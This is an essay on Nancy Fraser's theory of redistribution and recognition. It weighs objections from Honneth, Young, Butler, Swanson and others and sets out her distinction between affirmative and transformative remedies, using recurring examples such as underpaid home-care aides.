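Rawls asks how a society should distribute "primary goods", the things people need whatever their plans in life. These include rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. As Fraser reads him, he sometimes means that income and jobs support people's self-respect, and sometimes treats self-respect itself as an especially important good. Either way, a Rawlsian can object to a law that bars one group from juries even if nobody loses money. Zurn, in *Recognition, Redistribution, and Democracy* (2005), describes the resulting theory as one in which misrecognition is a form of maldistribution.

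Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, looks at what people are able to do and be, including whether they are able "to appear in public without shame". This requires more resources in some places than in others. For example, shoes that go unnoticed in a village may make their owner look poor in a city.

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, goes furthest in bringing culture into a theory of distribution. He treats access to an intact "cultural structure" as a primary good. Members of a minority whose language is dying out lack something that the majority gets without effort, so they can claim special rights as part of their fair share. Fraser calls Kymlicka the outstanding exception to her complaint that distributive theorists neglect culture. But she thinks his approach suits a state made up of several nations, such as Canada, better than one with many overlapping ethnic groups, such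 as the United States. Many people who seek recognition don't belong to a culture with clear boundaries, and they want equal standing in the society they already live in, not self-government. A gay couple that the law bars from marrying may share a language, a religion and a cuisine with the people who exclude them, so a lack of culture doesn't explain the injustice.

Fraser objects that most of the others suppose a just distribution of resources and rights is enough to prevent misrecognition. Her counterexample is an African-American banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to pick him up. He can afford the fare, and no law keeps him out of taxis. Drivers pass him by because of a widespread cultural pattern of seeing Black men as dangerous.

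The banker example shows that money and formal rights do not guarantee a person equal standing, but not that the contempt has nothing to do with economics. Zurn concludes too quickly that the banker's class position cannot have caused this harm. A driver who can't tell that the man is rich may associate Black passengers with poor neighbourhoods and refuse him for that reason. The banker would then be suffering from the economic position of *other* Black people, and ending Black poverty might in time weaken the stereotype. To show that racism has an independent cultural root, Fraser needs evidence about the whole group, such as whether contempt persists where the economic gap has closed.

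### Does Sen's approach already cover the banker?

The example is decisive against a theory that counts only income and legal rights. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher who has developed Sen's ideas, replied to Fraser that Sen's capability approach already covers such cases. *Sobre os conceitos de justiça e liberdade* (Fleck, 2013) sets out the relevant parts of that approach. Sen calls the things people may value doing or being "functionings", which range from having enough to eat to taking part in community life and having self-respect. A person's capability consists of the combinations of functionings within her reach. Income is only a means to functionings. In 1994, for example, income per head was nearly five times as high in Brazil as in Sri Lanka, yet Sri Lankans could expect to live longer.

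The banker is a small example of this, because his money does not get him a ride home. A measure of what he is able to do would count that loss, whatever its cause. Robeyns is therefore right that Sen does not fit the position Fraser attacks. In the 1995 article, Fraser had listed him with Rawls among theorists of economic injustice, though his account also covers self-respect and community life, which are not economic goods.

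Sen's capability measure can register a loss without explaining it. A cleaner who cannot afford a taxi and a banker whom no driver will pick up are both unable to ride home. The cleaner needs money, whereas the banker needs drivers to behave differently or a dispatch system that doesn't let them choose their passengers. To find the remedy, a capability theorist has to ask about both resources and cultural norms, as Fraser does. So Sen may offer a single measure of justice that meets her conditions, but anyone who uses it to remedy an injustice will still need both kinds of diagnosis.

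Fleck is not convinced by Fraser's criticism of Sen or by the advantages Robeyns claims for Sen's theory, and concludes that Fraser's and Sen's theories have very similar practical consequences. They differ more in how they set priorities. Sen lets democratic debate decide which capabilities matter most, and considers this a merit. Fleck points out that in very unequal societies, powerful groups can impose their own priorities on such a debate. Fraser at least has a rule that the urgent shortfalls are those that keep people from dealing with others as peers, though she too relies on debate to apply it.

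### Honneth's three spheres

Honneth's half of his 2003 book with Fraser is titled "Redistribution as Recognition". His argument starts from history, which the University of Regina lecture notes *Axel Honneth's approach to social justice* (2006) follow step by step. In feudal society, rank determined both a person's legal rights and their honour. As capitalism developed, Honneth's three forms of recognition split into separate spheres: love within the family; law, which gave people rights as citizens regardless of how highly others thought of them; and achievement, where esteem came to depend on what individuals accomplished, above all in paid work.

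Law and achievement both affect who gets what. Welfare rights rest on the argument that citizens need a minimum of resources to make use of their equal legal rights. Honneth thinks that pay above this minimum reflects whose work a society esteems. He writes that the rules for distributing goods "derive from the degree of social esteem enjoyed by social groups". Nicholas Smith adds in *Recognition, Culture and Economy* that people can use the idea of achievement both to justify unequal incomes and to attack unearned wealth.

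Women's work is Honneth's best example. A society that does not count housework and childcare as achievement pays nothing for them. He argues that a profession loses standing and pay once women fill it, even though the work is no simpler than before. On this account, the home-care aides earn little *because* people regard care as something women do naturally. Their campaign for higher wages is a struggle for recognition, even if nobody in it uses the word, because it seeks to change what counts as an achievement.

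Honneth also thinks that a theory of justice should begin with what people actually suffer. Many people suffer in ways that no movement has taken up, such as the isolation of the unemployed or the poverty of single mothers with few qualifications. He cites studies of peasant and labour movements in which injured honour and dignity were central to people's sense of injustice. If he is right, a single idea can describe the feeling that drives people to protest, justify their protest and identify what has to change, whereas no single idea in Fraser's theory does all three.

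Honneth also argues, drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, that democracy requires a fair division of labour. At work, people learn to solve problems together and win esteem for their contributions, which makes them willing to take part in politics. Zurn objects that people can learn the same things in families, congregations and clubs, so a country could have active citizens even if wages were unfair. If Honneth insists that only paid work can have this effect, he is wrong about the facts. If he counts reading groups and bowling leagues as part of the division of labour, his argument no longer gives a reason to change wages.

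### The laid-off worker

Fraser's counterexample to Honneth is a skilled white male industrial worker who loses his job when his factory closes after a speculative corporate merger. He is not a victim of racism or sexism, and nobody doubts his skill. Fraser argues that he loses his livelihood because firms compete to accumulate profit, and that a change in cultural values would not have saved it. She also lists factors other than esteem that affect wages, including the supply of labour, the balance of power between employers and workers, the cost of credit, exchange rates and the ease of moving production abroad.

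The case shows that someone can keep the respect of others and still lose his income. It separates the two less cleanly than it seems to, because, as Fraser acknowledges, people often look down on manual workers for the work they do. A board might close a plant more readily if it regards the people there as interchangeable. Fraser also assumes that the worker suffers an injustice, but by her own test that depends on what happens next. He might remain the peer of his neighbours if he had generous unemployment pay and found a new job within the year, but he probably would not in a town with one employer and no safety net.

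Zurn has a better example in the North American and European companies that have moved programming, payroll and product development to India and Southeast Asia. These are whole occupations that enjoy high esteem, yet their workers face falling wages or unemployment. A firm that can pay a programmer $20,000 instead of $120,000 has a reason to move the job even if it respects programmers as much as ever. Zurn also cites campaigns for a living wage for service workers, which he says usually fail in the United States because voters fear that employers will leave. This example is weaker, because a hotel cannot send its cleaning abroad and low regard for cleaners may well help to hold down their pay.

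### Honneth's reply about markets

Honneth answers that there is no market without norms. Companies can merge only because the law creates companies, protects property and enforces contracts. Trade needs trust, and money works only as long as people accept it as legitimate. If enough people felt wronged by the market's results, they could withdraw their consent. He takes the word "deregulation" as evidence that legal norms already organise the labour market and express the moral interests of those involved. One can extend the point to the laid-off worker. The law let investors borrow to buy his company and close the factory without asking him, and that law reflects a judgement about whose claims count.

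This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that markets are a force of nature, but it doesn't explain why the factory closed. Two factories could operate in the same country, under the same laws, with equally respected workers, and one could still close because a takeover had loaded it with debt while the other stayed open. Norms that both factories share cannot explain why only one closed.

Zurn traces the problem to the word "determine". When Honneth writes that cultural values determine what people earn, he may mean that they dictate it or only that they influence it. The example of the programmers shows that values do not dictate earnings. They do influence earnings, but Fraser agrees with that, and knowing it does not help reformers decide which of many influences to tackle in a given case. Honneth himself falls back on this weaker claim in his final reply to Fraser, where he denies making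 any claims about "the determinants of market occurrences themselves". Zurn considers this a practical failing as well as a theoretical one, because activists who treat a problem of mobile capital as one of esteem may persuade a country to value women's work more highly, only to see employers move to places where women's wages are lower.

Two categories don't identify the cause of a wage cut either. They only help an investigator remember to look for both economic and cultural causes. Zurn doubts that even two are enough, because neither Honneth nor Fraser has a full account of how law works.

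Smith is more sympathetic to Honneth. He thinks Fraser is wrong to say that Honneth must deny the existence of market mechanisms, since Honneth can accept that markets have causes other than norms and leave others to study them. But he also thinks Honneth overstates the power of norms. Honneth attributes the rise of welfare rights to the sheer persuasiveness of the moral reasons for them. Those reasons are as good as ever, yet governments across the advanced capitalist countries have cut welfare, so something besides good reasons must have contributed to the rise of those rights.

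Smith also has two objections to Fraser. He argues that one cannot say what an economy distributes without describing what people do at work and how they treat one another there, which already concerns recognition. He also points out that class subjects people to humiliation, shame and isolation as well as low pay, and that these harms are inseparable from their place in the economy.

Neither objection shows that recognition explains distribution. Relations at work do involve respect and disrespect, but it doesn't follow that these set the wage. A harm that people experience as a single thing can also have two causes. A man who loses his job when his workplace closes may well feel worthless, even though nobody's opinion of him caused the closure. Zurn concedes that people experience most economic harms as an affront and rejects only the inference that disrespect must have caused them. Smith's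 better contribution is a question he thinks Honneth has avoided. If markets depend on norms of recognition, as Honneth says, why do they so often undermine those norms, and is that an accident or part of what a market is?

### Attempts to combine the two theories

Thompson thinks Fraser and Honneth partly talk past each other. Following David Owen and James Tully, he notes that Fraser uses "recognition" in a restricted sense, for equality of status, while Honneth uses it in a general sense, for any appropriate acknowledgement of a person's value. They can therefore both be right when Fraser says recognition is distinct from redistribution and Honneth says it includes redistribution. Thompson adopts Honneth's meaning and keeps Fraser's account of how society works, including the political dimension she added later. Each of Honneth's three principles then sets requirements for culture, the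 economy and politics.

| | Love or care | Respect | Esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural norms | Value care work, whoever does it | Value autonomy, for example by teaching independent thinking in schools | Let people with different ways of life contribute to shared goals |
| Economy | Parental leave, benefits for carers or a citizen's income | Social rights that give everyone basic resources | Funding for education, and financial rewards for some contributions |
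| Politics | Forums in which people attend to one another's particular needs | Civil and political rights, such as free speech and the vote | An effective voice for all in deciding what the shared goals are |

Under the column on care, the home-care aides could ask for public acknowledgement, money and a hearing, all on the ground that a society owes something to those who look after others. The grid keeps culture and the economy in separate rows, because giving carers due acknowledgement does not by itself provide them with an income. The grid therefore does not reduce distribution to recognition in Fraser's sense. It takes from Honneth the reasons why people deserve certain things and from Fraser the areas in which a society can fail to provide them. Zurn recommends a similar division when he advises Honneth to keep his account of why disrespect is wrong and add a separate theory of capitalism.

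The combination is a problem for Fraser, because Honneth's principles rest on the ideal of self-realisation that she wanted to do without. Thompson suggests avoiding this by turning to the political philosopher David Miller, who defends principles of need, equality and desert. These roughly match Honneth's care, respect and esteem, but Miller's kind of defence requires no theory of how personalities form.

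*Social Justice in Terms of Capabilities and Recognition* criticizes Honneth's treatment of distributive justice and proposes to supplement it with the capability approach of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. The two fit together well, since information about what people can actually do would reveal losses that have nothing to do with esteem. The proposal also implies that a theory of recognition can't deal with distribution on its own.

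Popescu, who writes about the Roma minority, accepts that neither redistribution nor recognition is sufficient alone, but criticises Fraser for assigning them different logics and argues that they capture injustice only when they operate together. For example, an employer who turns a Roma applicant away because of a stereotype denies her both respect and a wage in a single act. Neither a fine paid to her nor a change in the employer's attitude would remedy both harms, although calling them two injustices can seem artificial.

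## Keeping the two apart in analysis without separating them in society

Fraser treats distribution and recognition as two questions to ask about any act, rule or institution. They can't be separate parts of society, because one act can deny a person both respect and a wage, as the employer's rejection of the Roma applicant does. Fraser reaches her view in the Tanner Lectures by rejecting three other accounts of how economy and culture are related.

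### Four ways to relate economy and culture

Suppose a public pay scale puts home-care aides below hospital porters. *Economism* is the view that culture reduces to the economy, so that status merely reflects class. On this view, the aides earn less because there is a large supply of workers with few alternatives, and the belief that care is unskilled is just a way to justify cheap labour. *Culturalism* is the reverse view, that class reduces to status. A culturalist would say the aides are poor because people think little of women's work. Fraser rejects both views for present-day capitalist societies but leaves open whether they fit other kinds of society. She argues that under capitalism, class and status influence each other, but a person's place in one does not match her place in the other.

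*Substantive dualism* is the view that economy and culture are separate domains, each with its own kind of justice. A substantive dualist would judge labour markets by their effects on people's material position, and the depiction of women's sexuality on MTV (Fraser's example) by its effects on their standing. The pay scale belongs to the labour market, so a substantive dualist would not examine the belief about care built into it.

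Wages reflect judgements about whose work matters, and television channels have to make money, so the economy and culture are not the separate domains that substantive dualism takes them to be. Substantive dualism also gives campaigners two unrelated tasks, one economic and one cultural, which Fraser wanted to connect. She thinks the view is tempting because capitalism created markets and other specialised economic institutions and set them apart from the rest of social life, which the economic historian Karl Polanyi called "society". Art, religion, education and public debate then seemed to form a cultural domain of their own.

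Fraser's own position, *perspectival dualism*, treats distribution and recognition as two perspectives that one can take on any practice. For each practice, she asks whether it supports or undermines both the objective and the intersubjective conditions of participatory parity. An investigator would examine the pay scale for what it lets the aides afford and for how it ranks them.

Fraser claims that only perspectival dualism can explain conflicts between redistribution and recognition. If status merely reflected class, a gain in income could never reduce the respect anyone receives, and culturalism rules out such conflicts in the same way. Substantive dualism, she says, confines each kind of politics to its own domain, so the two never meet. That doesn't follow, because separate things can still affect each other, as two countries with separate governments can damage each other's trade.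 A substantive dualist could admit that a cultural campaign may lead to people losing their jobs. The better reason to reject substantive dualism is that it examines only the economic or only the cultural side of each practice, when every practice has both.

### A welfare office and a closet

Welfare programmes exist to move money to people who need it, but Fraser proposes also examining how their norms affect the standing of single mothers. Alabama, for example, refused aid to children whose mother was living with a man or having a relationship with one, even if he did nothing to support them, until the Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1968. In terms of distribution, the harm was the lost payment. In terms of recognition, officials were also making a poor woman's sex life a condition of feeding her children, while homeowners who claimed mortgage tax relief faced no such questions. Larger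 payments alone would not have removed this second harm.

Life in the closet, where gay people hide their sexuality, has economic costs, though it looks like a matter of respect alone. Fraser takes the idea of examining these costs from a 1996 lecture by Jeffrey Escoffier. She writes of high "transaction costs", the economists' term for what people spend on making and maintaining an arrangement, beyond its price. A closeted teacher might rent a second flat that nobody sleeps in, leave her partner off her health insurance, and avoid the dinners where colleagues hear about promotions. She would then have less to live on than a colleague with the same salary.

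Neither inquiry depends on where the harm originated. Several objections to Fraser are aimed at claims about origins, so they weaken this method less than they weaken her 1995 article.

### Does the framework create the conflict it describes?

Iris Marion Young was an American political philosopher known for her work on justice and group difference. Young, in *Unruly Categories* (1997), agreed that some multicultural politics neglects economic questions but called Fraser's solution "worse than the disease". The full argument, which also appeared in Portuguese as *Categorias desajustadas* (2009), starts from something Fraser concedes:

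1. Economy and culture are inseparable in reality, and Fraser distinguishes them only for analysis.
2. By means of this distinction, she finds that feminist and antiracist movements have contradictory aims, because they want both to abolish a group's economic position and to affirm its identity.
3. A contradiction that appears only after a theorist has sorted people's aims under two headings may be a product of the headings.

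Fraser therefore needs independent evidence that the contradiction exists. Young thinks there is none in the case of "race", because people who affirm African-American culture usually do so to discredit the idea that "race" is a natural fact, which helps to abolish the category. She does see a real dilemma in feminism. If employers ignore sex when they set hours, leave and promotion rules, they favour men, but if they allow for women doing most of the caring, they may keep women in that role. Young points out that these are two rival policies of redistribution, so the dilemma isn't between redistribution and recognition.

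In *A Rejoinder to Iris Young*, Fraser answered that the political culture of the time had produced the divisions and that she had only described them. She recalled a march of a million Black men on Washington at which, she said, nobody made any socio-economic demands. She also recalled how economic leftists gloated when *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal, published a physicist's parody as a serious article.

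This evidence doesn't address Young's question, which was whether winning respect for a group gets in the way of ending its economic disadvantage. It suggests that economic and cultural activists were estranged, but people can be estranged even when their aims are compatible, and Fraser herself held that nobody has to choose between the two. Young's objection succeeds against the general dilemma of 1995, which Fraser gave up a year later, but it doesn't rule out particular conflicts. Suppose a city tops up the aides' wages through a fund for the needy, and a survey then finds that the families who employ them respect them less. Anyone can observe the higher pay and the lower respect without believing that economy and culture are opposites.

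Young also accuses Fraser of forgetting her own earlier work. In 1985 Fraser had criticised the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas for dividing society into a "system", made up of the market and state administration, and a "lifeworld", which includes the family and public debate. This division places housework in the lifeworld and so obscures its contribution to the economy. Fraser (2013), in *Fortunes of Feminism*, argues that Habermas made this mistake because he treated analytical distinctions as substantive ones. Young's comparison is fair when applied to Fraser's 1995 spectrum, which placed whole groups nearer to one side or the other. Perspectival dualism avoids the mistake because it requires an investigator to ask about both money and standing inside the home.

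### Why only two categories?

Young describes five "faces" of oppression: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. Fraser classed the first three as economic and the last two as cultural. Young objects that her own definition of powerlessness includes norms of respect as well as the division of labour, so it belongs on both sides. She also finds "redistribution" too broad, since it covers both a welfare payment and democratic control of investment. She would instead assess institutions separately on how they distribute goods, divide labour, assign the power to decide, and give meaning to people's lives. When a city puts a hazardous site beside a poor neighbourhood, for example, the location is a question of distribution, but who got to choose it may matter more.

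Fraser refuses to classify sexuality as economic partly because struggles against heterosexism and against capitalism do not automatically support each other. Swanson (2005) replies in *Recognition and Redistribution* that economic struggles don't automatically support each other either. If the aides' agency pays for a pay rise by cutting staff, the remaining aides earn more but have more work. Both effects are distributive, so someone looking only for conflicts between distribution and recognition would miss this conflict.

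Fraser defends having few categories as parsimonious. A stronger defence is that Young's five faces list things people suffer, whereas resources and standing are things a person needs to be anyone's peer. People can suffer in many ways even if they need only a few things to be peers, and an investigator can still make finer distinctions within each need. But participatory parity doesn't limit the needs to two. In 1995 Fraser followed Habermas in treating political institutions as partly economic and partly cultural, but she later made political representation a separate dimension. Young was right about this, and her objection applies to perspectival dualism as much as to the earlier version. Fraser can still take several perspectives on one practice, but "dualism" is no longer an accurate name for that approach.

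### Recognition as a means

Young also objects that Fraser treats recognition as an end in itself, when most movements want it as a means to economic and political equality. Supporters of schools based on African-American culture expect the schools to give students the skills and confidence to succeed in a white-dominated society. Indigenous peoples who want others to recognise them as distinct also claim land on which to build an economy. Gay and lesbian activists want equal treatment from employers, landlords, doctors and the police. Young allows exceptions, such as Quebec separatism, in which recognition may well be the goal.

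These examples correct the impression that identity politics is usually indifferent to money, though neither Young nor Fraser counts how often it is. They don't show that recognition is only a means. If it were, nobody could complain of contempt that didn't affect their resources, and Young says that indigenous movements value recognition for its own sake as well as for the land. Perspectival dualism can accommodate both motives, because we can use it to examine how a demand for recognition would affect people's resources, whatever the motives of those making it.

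### Butler on sexuality and the economy

Judith Butler wrote *Merely Cultural*, a lecture of December 1996, mainly against Marxists who dismissed newer social movements as a distraction from class. Butler says that Fraser's views are "in no way orthodox" but thinks that she repeats part of the mistake by placing sexuality at the cultural end of her spectrum. The main argument runs as follows:

1. An economy has to produce people as well as goods. Butler takes this from Friedrich Engels, who in 1884 included "the production of human beings themselves" in the material basis of history.
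2. Families produce people, and bring them up as men and women who will form heterosexual families in turn. Socialist feminists had argued this in the 1970s and 1980s.
3. Families of this kind depend on the suppression of other forms of sexuality.
4. The regulation of sexuality is therefore part of how the economy works, and struggles against it are not merely cultural.

Butler adds a list of material harms. The law treated the family as an economic unit and excluded gay couples from it, so a man might have no right to inherit from his partner, make emergency medical decisions for him, or receive his body from the hospital. People with HIV faced medical costs that kept them permanently in debt. Butler also cites the anthropologists Marcel Mauss and Claude Lévi-Strauss on societies where an exchange of gifts or brides moved goods and created social ties at the same time, so that no one could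 tell the economic part of the exchange from the cultural part.

In *Heterosexism, Misrecognition and Capitalism*, Fraser replies that the distinction is historical. Before capitalism and the state, status determined who got what, so anyone who lost standing also lost resources. Capitalism created specialised economic relations in which standing no longer determines income. On this view, the gift societies show only that the distinction does not apply everywhere. In the Tanner Lectures, Fraser adds that capitalism also separated the economy from kinship. Many intimate relationships now belong to a sphere of "personal life" removed from both production and child-rearing, and capitalism does not necessarily need to regulate them.

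Butler agrees with Fraser that capitalism created the division between economy and culture but, following Marx, regards it as an abstraction. They therefore disagree about how real the division is. Fraser's own claims about this seem to conflict, since she tells substantive dualists that the separation is a misleading appearance and tells Butler that capitalism really did separate the two. The claims are compatible if the first means that culture still operates within the economy and the second means that social standing no longer fixes income. A feudal lord's rank came with land, whereas a surgeon's sexuality doesn't fix her salary, though norms about sexuality can still influence whom a hospital hires.

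Butler's argument is weakest where it moves from families to *heterosexual* families. Capitalism needs somebody to raise the next generation of workers, but same-sex couples can do that. American firms stayed profitable after same-sex marriage became legal nationwide in 2015. Disney had extended health benefits to its employees' same-sex partners in the 1990s, and Southern Baptists, not investors, then boycotted the company. Butler could answer that marriage absorbed gay couples into the family and left the institution intact. That may be so, but it would mean that the family household serves capitalism whatever the sex of the adults in it.

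Butler's list of harms is harder to dismiss. A change in marriage law can fix inheritance and hospital rights without reorganising production, as Fraser's 1995 model predicts. Poverty among lesbians, which Butler also mentions, is different because a lesbian couple live on two women's wages. Unequal pay between the sexes therefore affects them twice, even if nobody discriminates against lesbians. Fraser was wrong to suggest in 1995 that maldistribution would disappear once the norms about sexuality changed. An analyst using perspectival dualism doesn't have to make that prediction, because they examine the couple's income as well as their standing.

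Fraser's best point against Butler is the moral one that gay people can prove their exclusion is unjust without showing that it costs them money or that their movement threatens capitalism.

### Does Fraser keep to her own rule?

Swanson accepts perspectival dualism but argues that Fraser fails to stick to it. If every practice is both economic and cultural, no injustice can have a purely economic or purely cultural origin. Yet Fraser calls the economic structure the "ultimate cause" of class injustice and the status order the ultimate cause of heterosexism. She also says the market follows "a logic of its own". Swanson thinks these phrases bring back the separate spheres that Fraser rejected.

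Swanson prefers the idea of *overdetermination*, as the Marxian economists Stephen Resnick and Richard Wolff use it. On this view, economic, political and cultural processes together make up every practice, and none of them is its root cause. She applies this to Fraser's example of the industrial worker who loses his job after a merger. His unemployment depends on banking and trade, on laws that let owners dismiss workers without consulting them, and on the belief that cutting labour costs is good business. Swanson adds that the worker did suffer misrecognition, because others treated him as an expendable commodity with no rightful part in the decision.

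Swanson is right to reject ultimate causes, and Fraser can give them up because her 1996 definition of a bivalent group no longer depends on them. The claim that no cause is more important than the rest is harder to accept. A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but someone trying to prevent the next fire should look for the match. Similarly, a reformer needs to know whether tighter takeover laws, cheaper credit or different ideas about management would have saved the worker's job. Swanson calls for detailed studies of such questions, but overdetermination provides no way to rank the causes they identify.

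She also doubts that capitalism is one unified system. Households, cooperatives, gifts and barter also produce or distribute things, and she cites an estimate that Americans spend more hours of their lives on household work than on capitalist production. She warns that theorists who see capitalism everywhere make the alternatives look hopeless. This is a useful reminder to look for distribution outside the market, but hours are a poor measure of influence, since a family may do most of its work at home and still plan every day around an employer's shifts.

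### The complaint that the line is too blurred

Nilsson, in *Rethinking Redistribution and Recognition*, objects that Fraser doesn't separate economy and culture clearly enough, whereas most critics attack her for separating them at all. Like Swanson, he follows Resnick and Wolff in defining class as the process in which some people produce a surplus and others, or they themselves, appropriate it. The exploited class exists only because of exploitation and would disappear with it, but women exist as a group because of cultural processes and would remain one if their economic disadvantages ended. Nilsson argues that Fraser treats the economic side of gender as if it were a class, and so wrongly concludes that redistribution would "put gender out of business".

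Fraser had qualified that conclusion by saying that justice would require abolishing gender *if* gender were only an economic division. But her 1995 dilemma, in which women must deny their distinctiveness to win redistribution, holds only if an equal division of labour would threaten that distinctiveness, and Nilsson gives good reason to think it would not. This is another objection to the dilemma that does not count against perspectival dualism.

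Nilsson also traces women's economic disadvantages to an unjust culture that legitimises certain forms of exploitation, not to capitalism as such. Even if he is right about their origin, these disadvantages may persist for other reasons. A pension based on years of paid work will penalise a woman for the decade she spent raising children, even if everyone now admires that work. Here Fraser's two perspectives are more useful than a single account of how the injustice began.

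His point about exploitation does affect perspectival dualism. If the aides won good pay, short hours and public respect while their agency still kept part of what their work earns, they would remain exploited on Nilsson's definition. Fraser says parity excludes exploitation because it prevents people from dealing with one another as peers, but these aides might have no such difficulty. A Marxist would see an injustice that her test misses. Fraser could reply that an employer's surplus isn't unjust if it leaves everyone able to live as equals. Sorting economic from cultural harms more carefully won't settle this disagreement, because it concerns what makes exploitation wrong.

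### Capitalism as more than an economy

Fraser later returned to the question of where the economy ends. La Vie des idées (2015) notes that Marx had only recently become central to her work, above all in her essay "Behind Marx's Hidden Abode". She developed the essay's ideas in *Capitalism: A Conversation in Critical Theory* (2018), written with the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, and in *Cannibal Capitalism* (2022).

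Marx looked behind the market, where workers and employers meet as free buyers and sellers, and located exploitation in the workplace. Fraser looks behind the workplace to the conditions it depends on. Employers need workers whom somebody has borne, fed and raised, mostly without pay. They also need materials and energy from nature, states that enforce contracts and, she argues, wealth seized from conquered and racialised peoples. She therefore calls capitalism an "institutionalized social order", which includes both an economy and the non-economic conditions that make it possible. The word "cannibal" in her title refers to how the pursuit of profit uses up these conditions without replacing them.

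In 1996 Fraser stressed that economy and society only appear to be separate spheres, and that this appearance is misleading. Her later theory treats the division between them as a real and defining feature of capitalism, because firms profit from care and natural resources that they don't fully pay for. According to this theory, people are wrong to think that the economy could stand on its own.

In her later theory, Fraser accepts much of Butler's first premise, since she treats raising people as indispensable to capitalism, but she still places that work outside the economy proper. The theory also partly answers Swanson's complaint about treating the economy as self-sufficient, though Swanson would probably still object to treating capitalism as one order with its own dynamic. It doesn't replace perspectival dualism, because explaining how capitalism produces injustices is different from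 judging whether a given arrangement is unjust. Some forms of misrecognition, such as a ban on same-sex marriage, are also hard to trace to capitalism's need for care, nature, states or seized wealth.

Fraser uses the term "boundary struggles" for conflicts over where the line between the economy and the rest of society should run, and the home-care aides' work can fall on either side of it. A daughter's care for her father is outside the economy, but the same tasks become part of it when an agency sends an aide to do them, and may earn the agency a profit. If the government then cuts the agency's funding, the aide loses her job and the daughter goes back to doing the work unpaid.

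## Choosing between correcting outcomes and changing structures

If the government restored the agency's funding, the aide would get her job back. But her wages would still depend on the next budget, and daughters would still be the ones who provide care when the money runs out. Restoring the funding is what Fraser calls an *affirmative* remedy, because it corrects the outcome but leaves the structure that produced it in place. A *transformative* remedy would change the structure. For home care, that might mean a public service that the aides help to run, and working hours short enough for sons as well as daughters to look after their parents.

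Fraser distinguishes affirmative remedies, which correct outcomes, from transformative ones, which change the processes behind them. She warns against confusing this distinction with the one between gradual and sudden change. Doubling the aides' wage supplement would be an affirmative remedy even if the government did it overnight, and a shorter working week would be transformative even if it took thirty years to introduce.

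### Four kinds of politics

Because both redistribution and recognition can be affirmative or transformative, Fraser ends up with four kinds of politics.

Fraser associates affirmative redistribution with the liberal welfare state, meaning the American kind that followed the New Deal. It lets poor people consume more but doesn't reorganise production. Transformative redistribution is socialism in a loose sense, and Fraser notes that almost nobody still defends a fully planned economy. It includes universal welfare programmes, steeply progressive taxes, full employment, a large public sector, some collective ownership and democratic decisions about economic priorities. Social democracy falls in between. Blunden doubts that "redistribution" captures what socialists want, because they object to a few owners deciding what a country produces, which is closer to a political injustice than to an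 unfair division of wealth.

Fraser identifies affirmative recognition with mainstream multiculturalism, which wins more respect for groups that others look down on but doesn't question how people came to be divided into those groups. She identifies transformative recognition with deconstruction, which tries to loosen the categories. In her example of sexuality, gay-identity politics treats being gay as an identity with a content of its own, much like an ethnicity, and seeks respect for it. Queer politics treats "homosexual" and "heterosexual" as labels that make sense only by contrast with each other, and aims to replace them with many shifting differences. Fraser concedes in a note that queer politics has to rally people as "queers" before it can dissolve these categories, so it may strengthen the group in the short run.

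| | Affirmative | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Liberal welfare state: reallocates existing goods among existing groups. It reinforces group differences and can cause misrecognition. | Socialism: restructures how people produce things and who controls production. It blurs group differences and can remedy some misrecognition. |
| Recognition | Mainstream multiculturalism: reallocates respect among existing groups with their existing identities. It reinforces group differences. | Deconstruction: restructures the patterns by which people value one another. It destabilises group differences. |

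### Why repeated aid might backfire

Fraser prefers transformative remedies mainly because she expects affirmative redistribution to stigmatize its recipients over time. Aid that leaves the causes of poverty alone has to be given again and again. Onlookers see the same people receiving help year after year and conclude that they are "inherently deficient and insatiable". Eventually the recipients may even look privileged. Although the official justification is that all persons have equal worth, in practice the aid spreads the belief that some are worth less. Under a transformative remedy, everyone uses the same services and can find work, so no group stands out as the recipient of other people's generosity.

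This argument assumes that onlookers blame the recipients and not the structure. Repetition alone can't explain why they would, since a retired engineer may draw a state pension every month for twenty years without anyone calling him insatiable. Fraser divides affirmative aid into social insurance, for people with stable jobs, and means-tested public assistance, for people with little or no work. She says public assistance is what makes the poor a target of hostility.

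Stigma seems to depend on whether a programme singles people out, as American welfare notoriously does, which is a separate question from whether the remedy is affirmative or transformative. A flat child benefit for every family doesn't mark out the poor, yet it leaves the structure of the economy unchanged. Fraser counts universal programmes as part of the transformative package, which makes transformation look more necessary for avoiding stigma than it is.

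### Which remedies go together

Fraser drew up the four categories to soften a dilemma she then believed in, that redistribution makes groups less distinct while recognition makes them more distinct. With four options instead of two, she could look for a pair whose effects on groups did not conflict.

The welfare state conflicts with deconstruction. People running a hiring programme for women have to keep deciding who counts as a woman, while deconstruction aims to make that question matter less. Socialism also conflicts with multiculturalism. A socialist feminist wants to end the division of labour that makes women the carers, whereas a campaign to honour women's caring nature gives them a reason to stay in that role. People sometimes defend such mixtures by calling one part temporary, so that affirmative action now would give way to a society blind to sex later. Fraser sees no formal contradiction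 in this, but she doubts that, in practice, stressing a difference now will help to dissolve it later.

The two remaining pairs look compatible, and Fraser applies both to gender. One combines affirmative action with cultural feminism. Affirmative action secures women a fair share of existing jobs and university places without altering the number or nature of either. Cultural feminists try to raise people's regard for femininity but don't question why people sort qualities by gender. Both approaches emphasize the difference between the sexes, so neither obstructs the other, but Fraser expects the combination to go badly. Affirmative action doesn't address unpaid work at home or the split between men's and women's occupations, so institutions have to keep making special efforts, and women come to seem always in need of them. If cultural feminists also insist that women are different, people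 who already resent affirmative action have another grievance.

The other pair combines socialist feminism, which would reorganise paid and unpaid work, with deconstructive feminism, which would loosen the opposition between masculine and feminine. Fraser thinks each depends on the other. People can't treat gender as fluid while the economy still divides them by it, and only rough social equality would leave everyone free to remake their identities. She also expects this pair to cause less resentment, because nobody would appear to be getting special treatment.

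She reaches the same conclusion about "race". Affirmative action combined with Black cultural nationalism invites a backlash, which antiracist socialism combined with a deconstruction of the Black–white opposition should avoid. Her notes record an awkward objection from the historian Ted Koditschek, who pointed out that people who are attacked *as* Black can hardly help embracing Blackness as a source of pride, whereas Jews in America have more room to take their identity lightly. Fraser also observes that indigenous peoples do not want to disappear as groups, and she leaves open whether her conclusion holds for nationality and ethnicity.

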